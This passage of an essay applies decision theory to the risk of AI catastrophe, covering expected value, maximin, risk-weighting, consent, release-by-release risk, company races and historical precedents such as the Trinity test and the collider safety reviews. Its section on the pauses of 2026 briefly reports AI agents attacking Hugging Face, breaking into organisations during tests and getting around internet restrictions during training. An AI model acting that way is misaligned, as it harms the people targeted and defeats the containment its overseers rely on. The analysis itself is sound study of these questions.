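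It is surprisingly hard to find a rule that avoids this. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability 0.1% lower again, and so on. After 50,000 trades, each of which looked like an improvement, the person dies that night, holding a ticket that had a less than one in 10²¹ chance of giving 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years.

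Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory for choosing between risky options must have at least one of three unattractive features. A *reckless* theory recommends giving up any certain good for a chance, however tiny, of something sufficiently better. A *timid* theory sometimes rules out accepting a very slightly lower probability of winning a prize, however much better the prize becomes. A *non-transitive* theory can rank each option in a series above the one before it without ranking the last above the first.

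Timidity has odd consequences. The most natural timid view is that value has a ceiling, as Jones's model assumes for consumption. If the ceiling applies to the total value of all lives, the importance of saving people from poverty could depend on how many happy people lived in distant galaxies long ago. Another suggestion is to ignore all probabilities below some threshold. But ten more years of life could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability that might be below the threshold. The rule would then ignore a good chance of ten more years just because the outcomes were described in fine detail. More careful versions avoid this problem, but Beckstead and Thomas argue that they are still implausibly timid.

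None of this justifies ignoring a 1% chance that AI kills everyone. People already pay to avoid a chance of death a hundred times smaller, 1 in 10,000, and Jones derives the value of life from those payments. A 1% risk also doesn't need astronomical stakes to matter. Jones's planner rejects some gambles that carry a 2% risk, without giving any special weight to the distant future.

The objection is stronger against extremely low cutoffs. Someone who refused to build AI at a risk of one in a trillion, because of the 10²³ people who might otherwise live, would be basing the decision on a tiny probability. The objection also applies to a small donor whose money might lower the risk by one part in a trillion, though not to a company or government whose decision could change the risk by whole percentage points. It also counts against some arguments for launching, because a planner who accepts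 a 99.6% risk of extinction for the sake of a very long future is behaving much like the person who keeps trading with the devil.

### One decision and several rules

Some people reject expected value for more ordinary risks too, because they think a decision this important should be made more cautiously. A hypothetical choice between launching advanced AI now, waiting ten years, and giving it up for good shows what difference this makes.

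| Option | Chance of catastrophe | Value if catastrophe | Value otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 1% to 30%, mean 10% | 0 | 100 |
| Wait | 0.5% to 15%, mean 5% | 0 | 92 |
| Stop | None | – | 75 |

Waiting halves the risk, but a later success is worth less because many people will have died by then. For now, AI is the only danger in the example.

With the mean credences, going has an expected value of 90, waiting 87.4 and stopping 75, so the person should go. Waiting would have the highest expected value if the risk of launching now were between about 15% and 37%, and stopping would if the risk were higher. The range includes values on both sides of 15%, so it isn't enough on its own to choose between going and waiting.

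Suppose the person also counts future generations and values a catastrophe at −1,000 instead of 0. Going is then worth −10, waiting 37.4 and stopping 75. Stopping is now the option with the highest expected value, even without any special aversion to risk.

### Maximin and precaution

The simplest cautious rule is maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Going and waiting could both end at 0, while stopping guarantees 75, so maximin selects stopping. The result would be the same if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion, or if a successful launch were worth a million instead of 100. Maximin is hard to accept as a general rule, since it would also forbid crossing the road to collect a fortune.

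Its defenders therefore restrict it to special circumstances. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner bases a version of the precautionary principle on three conditions from John Rawls's theory of justice: people have no reliable way to assign probabilities to the outcomes, they care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and the other options have outcomes they could hardly accept. Gardiner's example, which Sunstein (2024) quotes in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, is a choice between two gambles with unknown probabilities. The first could bring either $100 or being shot, and the second either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people would choose the second, because an extra $50 isn't worth the risk of being shot.

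Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. Hopster, a philosopher who defends a version of the principle, says everyone who writes about it seems to agree on this. Without this requirement, the mugger's threat would justify precautions too.

Extinction by AI clearly meets Rawls's condition about unacceptable outcomes. Whether it meets the condition about probabilities depends on how much one trusts the range. If the person really knows that the risk is between 1% and 30%, they know quite a lot. Sunstein calls this bounded uncertainty. Going ahead is better than stopping whenever the risk is below 25%, so a range of 1% to 20% would settle which is better, but a range of 1% to 30% doesn't.

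The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. If AI would mainly make rich people richer, they might care as little about the gain as about Gardiner's extra $50, and Jones's ceiling on the value of consumption supports this. But a cure for cancer isn't a trivial gain to someone with cancer. Anyone who expects AI to lengthen lives greatly can't appeal to Gardiner's principle unless they expect the same cures from safer technology.

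Sunstein, a legal scholar who has worked on American regulation, calls the rule generally "a terrible idea" for regulation in *Maximin* (2020), though he thinks it can be attractive when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. In his 2024 paper, he concedes that it might seem appropriate when nobody can assign probabilities at all, but says it can still do harm if avoiding the worst case costs a great deal, requires giving up very large benefits or creates new dangers of unknown size.

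### Giving bad outcomes more weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a more moderate rule, risk-weighted expected utility. It considers every outcome but lets a cautious person give the worse ones more weight than their probabilities. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) illustrates the rule with a choice between careers in law and music. Success in music is worth 10 and has a 10% chance, success in law is worth 1 and has a 99% chance, and failure at either is worth nothing. Music has a slightly higher expected value, 1 compared with 0.99. A cautious person might instead multiply the value of success by the square of its probability, which gives 0.1 for music and 0.98 for law.

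This differs from the risk aversion (γ) in Jones's model, which concerns how much extra consumption is worth. Buchak's would-be musician may value success at exactly 10 and still not want to risk a whole career on a 10% chance of it.

In the AI example, squaring the chance of avoiding catastrophe gives 0.9² × 100, or 81, for going, and 0.95² × 92, or 83, for waiting. Stopping is still worth 75, because its outcome is certain. So a person who would go based on expected value should wait under this rule. Higher powers make the rule more cautious. Going is best for powers up to about 1.5, waiting from there to about 4, and stopping above that.

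Buchak thinks reasonable people can differ widely on how cautious to be, and that no argument can show that one attitude is right. When we decide for others and don't know how they feel about risk, she proposes that we assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. She applies this to the effects of climate policy on future people. She adds that attitudes to risk matter most for a gamble that people take only once, since good and bad luck tend to average out over many repetitions. Launching superintelligence is a very clear case of a single gamble.

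Another philosopher, Richard Pettigrew, found that the rule can have a very unwelcome result. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew, 2022) describes a donor who can pay to make extinction slightly less or slightly more likely. If humanity survives, there is a one in 100,000 chance of a billion years of great happiness and a one in 10 million chance of a billion years of equally great misery. The happy future is a hundred times more likely, so expected value strongly favours preventing extinction.

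A moderately cautious donor, who would rather be sure of seeing 35 new species of bird than toss a coin for 100 or none, raises probabilities to the power of 1.5. This gives the happy future a weight of about one in 32 million and the miserable one about one in 7 million. The miserable future therefore matters more, and under this rule the donor should pay to hasten extinction. Pettigrew expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with adding up happiness and suffering over a billion years. He remains undecided himself, and doesn't say that anyone should pay to hasten extinction.

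Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that even a very cautious donor would do better to work directly against whatever could make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism, than to hasten extinction. For the same reduction in the chance of misery, replacing miserable futures with good ones is always better than replacing them with extinction. Attempts to hasten extinction would also probably involve weapons or disasters that could make a miserable future more likely.

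They also doubt that we should use future people's attitudes to risk at all, because our choices affect who those people are. Suppose a woman could either have a cautious child now, whose life will be very happy or very unhappy, or wait and have a different child, who will love risk and is certain to have a merely satisfactory life. A cautious person would prefer the certain life and a risk-lover the gamble, so whichever child she has, by that child's attitude to risk she should have had the other. She therefore can't decide by following the preferences of whoever will exist. The decision whether to launch superintelligence would affect who is born on a far larger scale, so we can't work out the right amount of caution from the attitudes of the people it will affect.

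Pettigrew's result is still relevant to decisions about AI. The example above values every catastrophe at 0, but a permanent AI-run dictatorship could be worse than extinction. If so, a cautious person should care a great deal about which kind of catastrophe AI might cause, and be especially reluctant to risk lasting misery.

### Judging by the worst credence in the range

Buchak's rule uses a single probability, and the mean of 10% doesn't show how unsure the person is. Many people dislike that kind of uncertainty in itself, which economists call ambiguity aversion. If there is a prize for drawing a red ball, they prefer to draw from a bag with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture. They also prefer the 50-50 bag when the prize is for drawing a black ball, so the reason can't just be that they believe the unknown bag contains fewer red balls.

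*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes ambiguity aversion, which is a pessimistic response to not knowing the probabilities, from giving bad outcomes extra weight, which someone can do even when they know the probabilities exactly. The best-known formal version of ambiguity aversion comes from the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. Their rule calculates each option's expected value using the least favourable credence in the range, then chooses the option with the highest result.

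In the example, the least favourable credence is a 30% risk of catastrophe from launching now. Launching is then worth 70, waiting 0.85 × 92, or 78.2, and stopping 75, so the rule recommends waiting. Unlike maximin, the rule doesn't treat catastrophe as certain, and it can recommend launching if the highest risk in the range is low enough. If someone also squares the chance of avoiding catastrophe, the value of launching falls to 49 and the value of waiting to 66.5, so they should stop.

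The rule depends entirely on one end of the range. It gives the same recommendation to a person whose credence runs from 1% to 30% as to one who is sure the risk is 30%, even if the first person thinks the higher figures are far less plausible. A single pessimistic model can therefore determine the recommendation if the person includes its estimate in the range.

### When standing still is also dangerous

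So far we have assumed that stopping is completely safe, which favours it under every cautious rule. Suppose instead that giving up AI for good leaves a 20% chance that something else destroys humanity, that waiting ten years carries a 2% chance, and that a successful launch would remove these dangers. The table gives the new values, and its last column shows what each rule recommended before.

| Rule | Go | Wait | Stop | Best option | Best option if AI is the only danger |
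|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 90 | 85.7 | 60 | Go | Go |
| Expected value, catastrophe at −1,000 | −10 | 16.7 | −140 | Wait | Stop |
| Maximin | 0 | 0 | 0 | None | Stop |
| Risk-weighted (square) | 81 | 79.7 | 48 | Go | Wait |
| Worst credence | 70 | 76.6 | 60 | Wait | Wait |
| Worst credence, risk-weighted | 49 | 63.8 | 48 | Wait | Stop |

None of the rules recommends stopping any more. Maximin doesn't favour any option, because every option could end in catastrophe. The person who counts future generations now prefers waiting to stopping, since the other dangers threaten those generations too. Risk-weighting now favours going over waiting, because waiting has two ways to go wrong. But if the danger during the ten years were 1% instead of 2%, waiting would be slightly better again, at 81.4.

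Sunstein argues in *The Paralyzing Principle* that there are risks on all sides, so a principle that forbids every risky step also forbids doing nothing. Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic helps a little by ruling out invented dangers, but nuclear war and engineered pandemics are realistic too.

A cautious rule can also favour haste when someone is very unsure about the other dangers. Suppose the person thinks the risk during the ten-year wait could be as high as 15%. Waiting is then worth 66.5 when judged by the worst credence, and launching now is worth 70, so the rule favours launching now. A pessimist about AI and a pessimist about the rest of the world can therefore apply the same precautionary rule and reach opposite decisions. To choose between them, we need evidence about how dangerous both the launch and the next ten years without it would be.

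## Consent, repeated gambles and competition

The models so far have a single planner who decides once for everybody. In reality, a handful of competing companies decide again with every new system, and the people whose lives are at stake have almost no say.

### Asking the passengers

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi ride with your two closest relatives. A canal bridge has just started to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to decide whether to release GPT-5. In Altman's case, nobody knows the probability, far more lives are at stake, and, unlike the driver, he does not ask the people at risk. Häggström thinks each of these differences gives Altman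 a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

The difference in stakes is less clear-cut than that, because the possible benefits are also far larger. If one of your relatives were having a heart attack, and waiting for the bridge would raise their chance of dying by 10 percentage points, waiting would cause 0.1 deaths on average and jumping would cause 0.04. You might then tell the driver to jump, but the driver would still need your permission, because it can be wrong to force a gamble on people even when it is a good one for them.

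In medicine, informed consent lets patients hear the risks and refuse. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that this doesn't carry over to large projects, because almost none could go ahead if everyone affected had a veto. If one person in a million objected to advanced AI, there would be 8,000 vetoes. A weaker rule "leaves individuals without the right to opt out", so Hansson wouldn't call it informed consent. He also objects that asking for consent presents people with a finished plan, when they should help work out the alternatives. For AI, those might include slower development, or more limited systems that still produce some of the cures.

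A universal veto would also let people block a pause, since someone dying of a disease that AI might cure never agreed to wait. One reply is that a pause leaves this person no worse off than before, while a failed launch kills people who would otherwise have lived. This reply seems right to many people. It relies on a moral difference between killing and failing to save, which the models of Jones and Bostrom leave out.

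Häggström therefore asks for collective consent. In 2025 he wanted elections in which AI risk was central to the campaigns and voters understood the subject. In his 2026 essay on Bostrom, he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. No institution could hold such a vote today. The vote also wouldn't give each person a patient's right to refuse, since a majority could still impose the risk on everyone who voted against it.

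The voting rule matters a great deal because people have different cutoffs. If everyone must agree, the most cautious person's cutoff applies. Under majority rule, roughly the median person's cutoff applies, and when a company decides alone, its own cutoff applies.

The best-known demand for collective consent is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and a broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, objects in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that companies are going ahead without broad public consent. More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

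Both conditions have to hold, so public enthusiasm couldn't justify a launch that scientists considered dangerous. But the Statement doesn't specify what probability would count as safe, how large a majority would count as "strong", or which countries it would have to come from. SiliconANGLE (2025) connects the public support condition to a poll of 2,000 American adults that the institute had published two days earlier. In that poll, 64% thought that work on superhuman AI should wait for proof of safety or never go ahead, but Americans are about 4% of the people it would affect.

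### What risk the public would accept

Few surveys measure directly how much risk people would take. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes one that does, an Australian survey of 933 people. Half of the respondents wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years, so the median cutoff for these benefits is around 1%. Bostrom's simplest formula gave a cutoff of 33% for the extra years alone.

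The same survey found that 80% of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. At current death rates, about 8% of the people now alive would die of ordinary causes during those ten years. If AI could have saved them, and only the survival of existing people mattered, the delay would cause more deaths than it prevented. A majority supported even a 50-year delay, though many of them wouldn't live to see it end. Supporters may care about humanity's survival for its own sake, doubt that AI will save many lives, or not have thought about who would die in the meantime.

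These answers concern a "catastrophic" risk, which need not mean extinction, and Noetel's article paraphrases the questions without giving their exact wording. Stated cutoffs can also change easily. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) asked Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. In an experiment with 1,000 people, the median answer was 20%, but only 9.5% among people who had first considered the same question for a city of a million. Yet the two groups gave extinction about the same priority when they compared it with problems like healthcare and homelessness.

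In an earlier study by Coleman and colleagues, the median answer to the priority question was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. These answers don't measure how much risk people would accept, because someone can think healthcare is more urgent than preventing extinction and still refuse to let a company add a 1% chance of extinction.

Opinion polls on AI use simpler questions. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports a Politico survey of 2,064 American adults in mid-September. In it, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of this and 26% a moderate one. When asked what to do, 48% wanted to pause development, 31% wanted to continue and 22% didn't know. So at least 15% saw a moderate or greater risk but didn't choose a pause. Less than a majority chose one, though Blaze Media concludes that the American people are "on board" with slowing down.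 In a CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Opposition is much stronger when the question is about superintelligence. In the small, informal American polls reported in *my hobby running deranged surveys*, 75% thought building superintelligent AI was a bad idea and 6% thought it was a good one. Support doubled to 12% for AI that improves itself, which many researchers expect to lead to superintelligence. The pollster had earlier asked 38 people at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, what AGI (artificial general intelligence) stands for, and only 63% knew. Häggström's well-informed electorate is therefore a long way off. The polls are good evidence that most people haven't agreed to the gamble, but much weaker evidence of the exact risk they would accept if they understood the choice.

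### A 2% risk at every release

Häggström also warns against applying a cutoff like Aaronson's 2% to one AI system at a time. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6, GPT-7 and every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If each release carries an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving n releases is 0.98ⁿ, which drops below one half at n = 35. To keep the total risk for 35 releases within 2%, the average release could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700.

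A cutoff sets how much risk to accept for a given benefit, so the risk and the benefit have to cover the same activity. Aaronson's 2% was the risk he would accept in exchange for answers to all of humanity's greatest questions. A chatbot that brings those answers slightly closer doesn't justify the full 2%, and a company that accepts 2% at each release takes the full risk every time. The limit should apply to the whole programme, with each release using up part of it.

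*On extinction risk over time and AI* draws the stronger conclusion that humanity should refuse all extinction risks from now on, because people who accept one for what seems a good reason will hear good reasons to accept others. The article compares accepting such risks repeatedly to playing Russian roulette a hundred times for a million dollars a game, which leaves about a one in 83 million chance of surviving. The article makes exceptions for AI that lowers the total risk of extinction and for cases where the alternative is even worse than extinction.

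But the total risk from repeated releases can stay low if the risk of each one falls fast enough. If the first release carried a 2% risk and every later one carried half the risk of the one before, the total would never reach 4%. A commenter on the article adds that a successful launch of superintelligence might end the series. That could justify taking more risk on that launch, but not on the dozens of releases before it, because after each of those humanity still faces the next one.

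The assumption of independence is also doubtful. If the main uncertainty is whether AI of this kind is dangerous at all, the risks of successive releases depend on the same unknown fact. The table shows three ways in which the first release could carry a 2% risk.

| Where the 2% comes from | Total after 1 release | After 10 | After 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate 2% risk each time | 2% | 18% | 51% |
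| A 10% chance that AI is dangerous, in which case each release carries a 20% risk | 2% | 9% | 10% |
| A 2% chance that AI is dangerous, in which case the first release is fatal | 2% | 2% | 2% |

In the middle row, every safe release is evidence that AI isn't dangerous. After ten safe releases, the risk from the next one is only about 0.2%. This reasoning works if later systems are like earlier ones. If they are more capable, ten safe releases of systems too weak to take over the world provide little evidence about one that could. The risk might then rise with each release, and the total risk could be higher than in the top row.

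### Betting everything

Aaronson has defended AI development by comparing its critics with the campaigners against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, who were sure they were saving the world but, in his view, left it more dependent on fossil fuels. One counterargument is based on gambling.

Suppose a player starts with $1,000 and can repeatedly bet any part of it on a coin toss at double or nothing. The player guesses correctly 75% of the time, so each dollar bet becomes $1.50 on average. Betting everything every time gives the highest average result, about $640 billion after 50 tosses, but the player has only a one-in-1.8-million chance of winning every toss and otherwise ends with nothing. Under the Kelly criterion, a rule for making money grow as fast as possible in the long run, the player bets half the money each time. It then typically grows by about 14% per toss, and the player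 never loses all of it.

The analogy suggests that societies should bet often on new technologies but never stake everything on one. Reactor accidents and harmful drugs have killed people, but the survivors could learn from them and carry on. Suppose a society tries ten technologies, each with an even chance of failing. If it can recover from the failures, it can expect about five successes. If any failure would kill everyone, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving all ten.

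Taken literally, the Kelly criterion is too strict for decisions about survival. It treats losing everything as infinitely bad, so like maximin it would rule out any option with even a tiny chance of extinction, including doing nothing if that also carries such a risk. It is also designed for a long series of bets, whereas humanity may launch superintelligence only once. The analogy with betting is more useful as a reason to look for smaller bets. A company can release a limited system and see what goes wrong before it builds one that could take over. Aaronson's comparison with nuclear power fits such limited systems better than superintelligence.

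### "Someone else will build it"

A company might agree that the total risk is too high and still carry on, because its competitors would build the same thing without it. It then counts only its marginal risk, which is the total risk if it takes part minus the total risk if it holds back. If the total is 20% without the company and 20.1% with it, the marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points. That is still 8 million expected deaths, but it is below all of Jones's cutoffs. If the company is more careful than its competitors and lowers the total to 19%, its taking part makes everyone safer.

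This argument assumes that competitors can and would build the system about as soon as the company would, and at least as dangerously. It also assumes that the company's presence doesn't make them hurry, and that if the company held back, no competitor would be persuaded to do the same and governments would not find it easier to stop the rest.

The history of the leading companies gives some reason to doubt this. According to Häggström, DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence to benefit all humanity. OpenAI's founders had a similar ideal but distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and later xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each new company may have been more careful than the last, but it also added a competitor. Aaronson reports that his critics accused OpenAI of baiting Google into a race by partnering with Microsoft. If they are right, OpenAI's marginal risk includes some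 of the risk from Google's faster work.

Even when every assumption holds, the argument fails if everyone uses it. Suppose five companies are equally close to superintelligence, and whichever finishes first will launch it with a 20% risk of catastrophe. If one drops out, another will finish at nearly the same time, so each company adds almost no risk by continuing. But if all five continue for that reason, humanity faces a 20% risk that it would avoid if they all dropped out.

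Marginal risk is the right measure for someone who can't influence the others, such as an engineer deciding whether to take a job, but not for a government that could stop all the companies in its country, or for several governments acting together. Companies are in between. A commenter on *On extinction risk over time and AI* points out that a single laboratory has little power to pause AI worldwide unless it helps to coordinate the others, and that many people stop thinking there because they assume coordination is impossible. A company can also keep working while offering to stop if its competitors do.

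Häggström compares the companies' behaviour to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if they cooperated. In such a game, an agreement needs penalties for anyone who breaks it. But company leaders who fear extinction may prefer to stop as long as everyone else does too. They would mainly need proof that the others had stopped, so inspections might be enough.

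### When the most optimistic company decides

Competition would raise the risk even if every company cared only about humanity. Suppose the true risk of launching is 20%, and each of ten companies would launch only if it believed the risk was below 10%. Each has a 10% chance of underestimating the risk enough to launch. If the companies judge independently, the chance that at least one launches is 65%.

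Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act for everyone, the most optimistic member decides, and that member is likely to have underestimated the danger. If at least six of the ten had to agree, the chance of a mistaken launch would fall to about 1 in 7,000. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because companies that read the same research and test their systems in similar ways make similar mistakes. But a company that wants to launch when its equally well-informed competitors don't should doubt its own estimate of the danger.

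Individual vetoes cause the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic person then decides and may block something worthwhile. Majority decisions avoid both problems, which is a reason to decide collectively even if nobody has a right to consent.

However, some actors care about more than humanity as a whole. In Binder's model, a government that feared its own destruction launched at a 9% risk, when humanity as a whole should have waited until the risk fell to 1%. Companies face a similar pressure, because competitors can overtake them much sooner than a war is likely to destroy a country. Suppose a company's leaders see a 20% chance each year of losing the race, and consider losing a tenth as bad as extinction. In the model, this has the same effect as a 2% yearly risk of extinction. If the launch risk falls by 10% a year, the company would launch when it reached about 17%. Even leaders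 who aren't reckless could do this if they believed the world would be considerably worse off with another company in the lead.

The same applies to countries. Some Americans argue that they must accept the risks of AI because China might otherwise use it to impose a worldwide dictatorship. Chinese leaders can make the same argument about the United States, and each country's haste gives the other a reason to hurry. Häggström replies that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be more eager than American ones to destroy the world. That makes an agreement possible, though each side would need to believe that the other was keeping it.

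### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic wrote the competition argument into its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It had previously promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would do so only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors. The change makes sense if a pause would only let a less careful company take the lead. But if every leading company adopted the same rule, none of them would have to pause in a close race, when they would be under the most pressure to cut corners.

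OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work that summer, even though the race was close. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, announced at the end of August that it had stopped external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after another OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during training, OpenAI said it would pause other training and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools.

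These pauses are evidence that competition doesn't make all delay impossible. But most were short or covered only part of the work, and they followed incidents that could have brought lawsuits and new regulation. A company can have selfish reasons to stop for two weeks after such an incident, but stopping for a year because of a danger that hasn't yet appeared is much harder, particularly if its competitors don't believe in the danger.

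On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a joint slowdown in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Earlier in the year, Häggström had criticised him for insisting that pushing ahead was the only option. According to a report in *Politico*, from the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Amodei feared that a swarm of uncontrolled models could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. His essay proposed placing independent evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

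Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators could give companies the proof they need to trust one another to stop, but a slowdown would still depend on an agreement. Kommersant points out that such an agreement between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could look like collusion and break American competition law.

A government could solve that problem by permitting the agreement or by setting the limits itself. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a law to ban the development of superintelligence, but Blaze Media reports that President Trump rejected the idea because he wants the United States to lead the AI race. The companies make the same argument about their competitors. Answering it at the national level requires an agreement that includes the other countries able to build such systems.

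## How limits were set for nuclear tests, colliders and ordinary hazards

A government that wanted to limit the risk from AI could look at how people have limited other dangers. Physicists have twice had to ask whether an experiment might destroy the world, before testing the atomic bomb and before switching on large particle colliders. Regulators have also spent decades setting limits on how often chemical plants, reactors and aircraft may kill people.

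### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked his colleagues at Berkeley what an atomic bomb would do to the air around it. The bomb's heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, which would release more heat, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon headed the Los Alamos laboratory, reported this concern to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe worked out how easily nitrogen nuclei fuse and found the danger "incredibly unlikely". He recalled this in a 1991 interview, which Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

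Emil Konopinski later did better calculations at Los Alamos, but his well-known report with Teller and Cloyd Marvin is dated August 1946, a year after the Trinity test of July 1945. Häggström, who compares the release of GPT-4 with Trinity, writes that the test went ahead despite the doubts in this report. The physicists may have had the same doubts in 1945, but the report did not exist yet.

The reaction can spread only if the air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it by radiation. Konopinski and his co-authors deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that every close collision between nitrogen nuclei causes a reaction. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, though only by a factor of roughly two at around 100 billion degrees. By their figures, heating enough air to that temperature would take the complete fission of more than a thousand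 tonnes of material, whereas the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. They concluded, in a summary reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, that no self-sustaining reaction "is likely to be started", but they still wanted further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

Bethe told Horgan that before the test he had been completely certain it was safe. But soon after the war, Time reported that he had told a Senate committee only that igniting the air or the sea seemed "extremely unlikely". A 1979 study ruled it out. It found that even if the oceans contained twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen), igniting them would take a bomb of 20 million megatons.

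### Compton's three in a million

The numerical limit first appeared in 1959, in a magazine interview with Compton by the novelist Pearl Buck. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) reports that Compton told her he would have stopped the test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives the same limit. Horgan gives one in three million, which is nine times stricter. Buck also reports Compton saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity, which sounds like a refusal to take any risk.

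Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, thinks Compton probably did give the figure, because Compton never corrected the article. In 1976 Bethe wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, but in 2000 he told Kent, through a colleague, that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. The figure can't have come from the physicists' work as we know it, because they compared energy gains with energy losses, and that comparison doesn't produce a probability.

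If Compton did apply this limit, he was willing to accept about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of 2.3 billion people, with no way of checking that the risk was any lower. If fear of a German bomb made the risk acceptable, the limit should have fallen when Germany surrendered, two months before the test.

### Cosmic rays and colliders

In 1999 newspapers asked whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York that smashes gold nuclei together, could destroy the Earth. The laboratory asked Jaffe, Busza and two other physicists to investigate. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* considered a black hole that swallows the planet, a change in the vacuum of space that spreads at the speed of light, and a strangelet, which is a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert any ordinary matter it touched into more of the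 same. A strangelet would be dangerous only if its kind of matter was stable in bulk, a very small lump could last long enough, the collider could make one, and it had a negative charge, so that it attracted nuclei. The reviewers relied mainly on theory, which suggested that each of these conditions was unlikely to hold.

Cosmic rays also provided evidence about the risk, because they have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, and none has changed the vacuum. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years, which puts the risk of a vacuum disaster below about 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

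The comparison is less direct for strangelets and black holes. Anything a cosmic ray creates when it hits the Moon keeps moving at great speed and might break up or pass straight through, while a head-on collision between two beams can leave the same object almost at rest inside the Earth. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) addressed this problem in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, which covers the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine at CERN, near Geneva. They estimated that cosmic-ray collisions with the Earth had already been equivalent to 100,000 LHC programmes. They also pointed to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast black holes. If the LHC could make black holes that quickly consume planets, cosmic rays would have made them too, and these stars would have disappeared long ago.

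### Multiplying a small bound by everyone alive

A CERN panel put the risk of a strangelet disaster at RHIC below 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years and called this safe. Kent multiplied that bound by the world's six billion people and got up to 120 expected deaths. The same calculation gives up to 60,000 for the weakest bound that Jaffe and colleagues derived from the Moon's survival, about 1 in 100,000. Kent argues that no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, so the panel's bound isn't reassuring by itself. The head of the CERN panel called the multiplication "absurd".

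The panel had also claimed that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, which is equal to 50 million ten-year runs. If the risk were as high as the bound allowed, the Earth would have a 63% chance of being destroyed in that time. The first version of the Brookhaven review described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the reviewers removed this description and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. Kent believes the government had approved the collider partly on the basis of the first version.

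Kent stresses that a bound isn't an estimate and that the real risk may be zero. He multiplies the bound because anyone who offers it as sufficient reassurance should be willing to go ahead even if the risk were that high. His criticism is sound only against the bounds taken alone, and it doesn't show that RHIC was dangerous. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) makes the same point about the flaws in both analyses. The reviewers could still say that theory ruled out a disaster, but how reassuring this is depends on how likely they were to be wrong about the theory.

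### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

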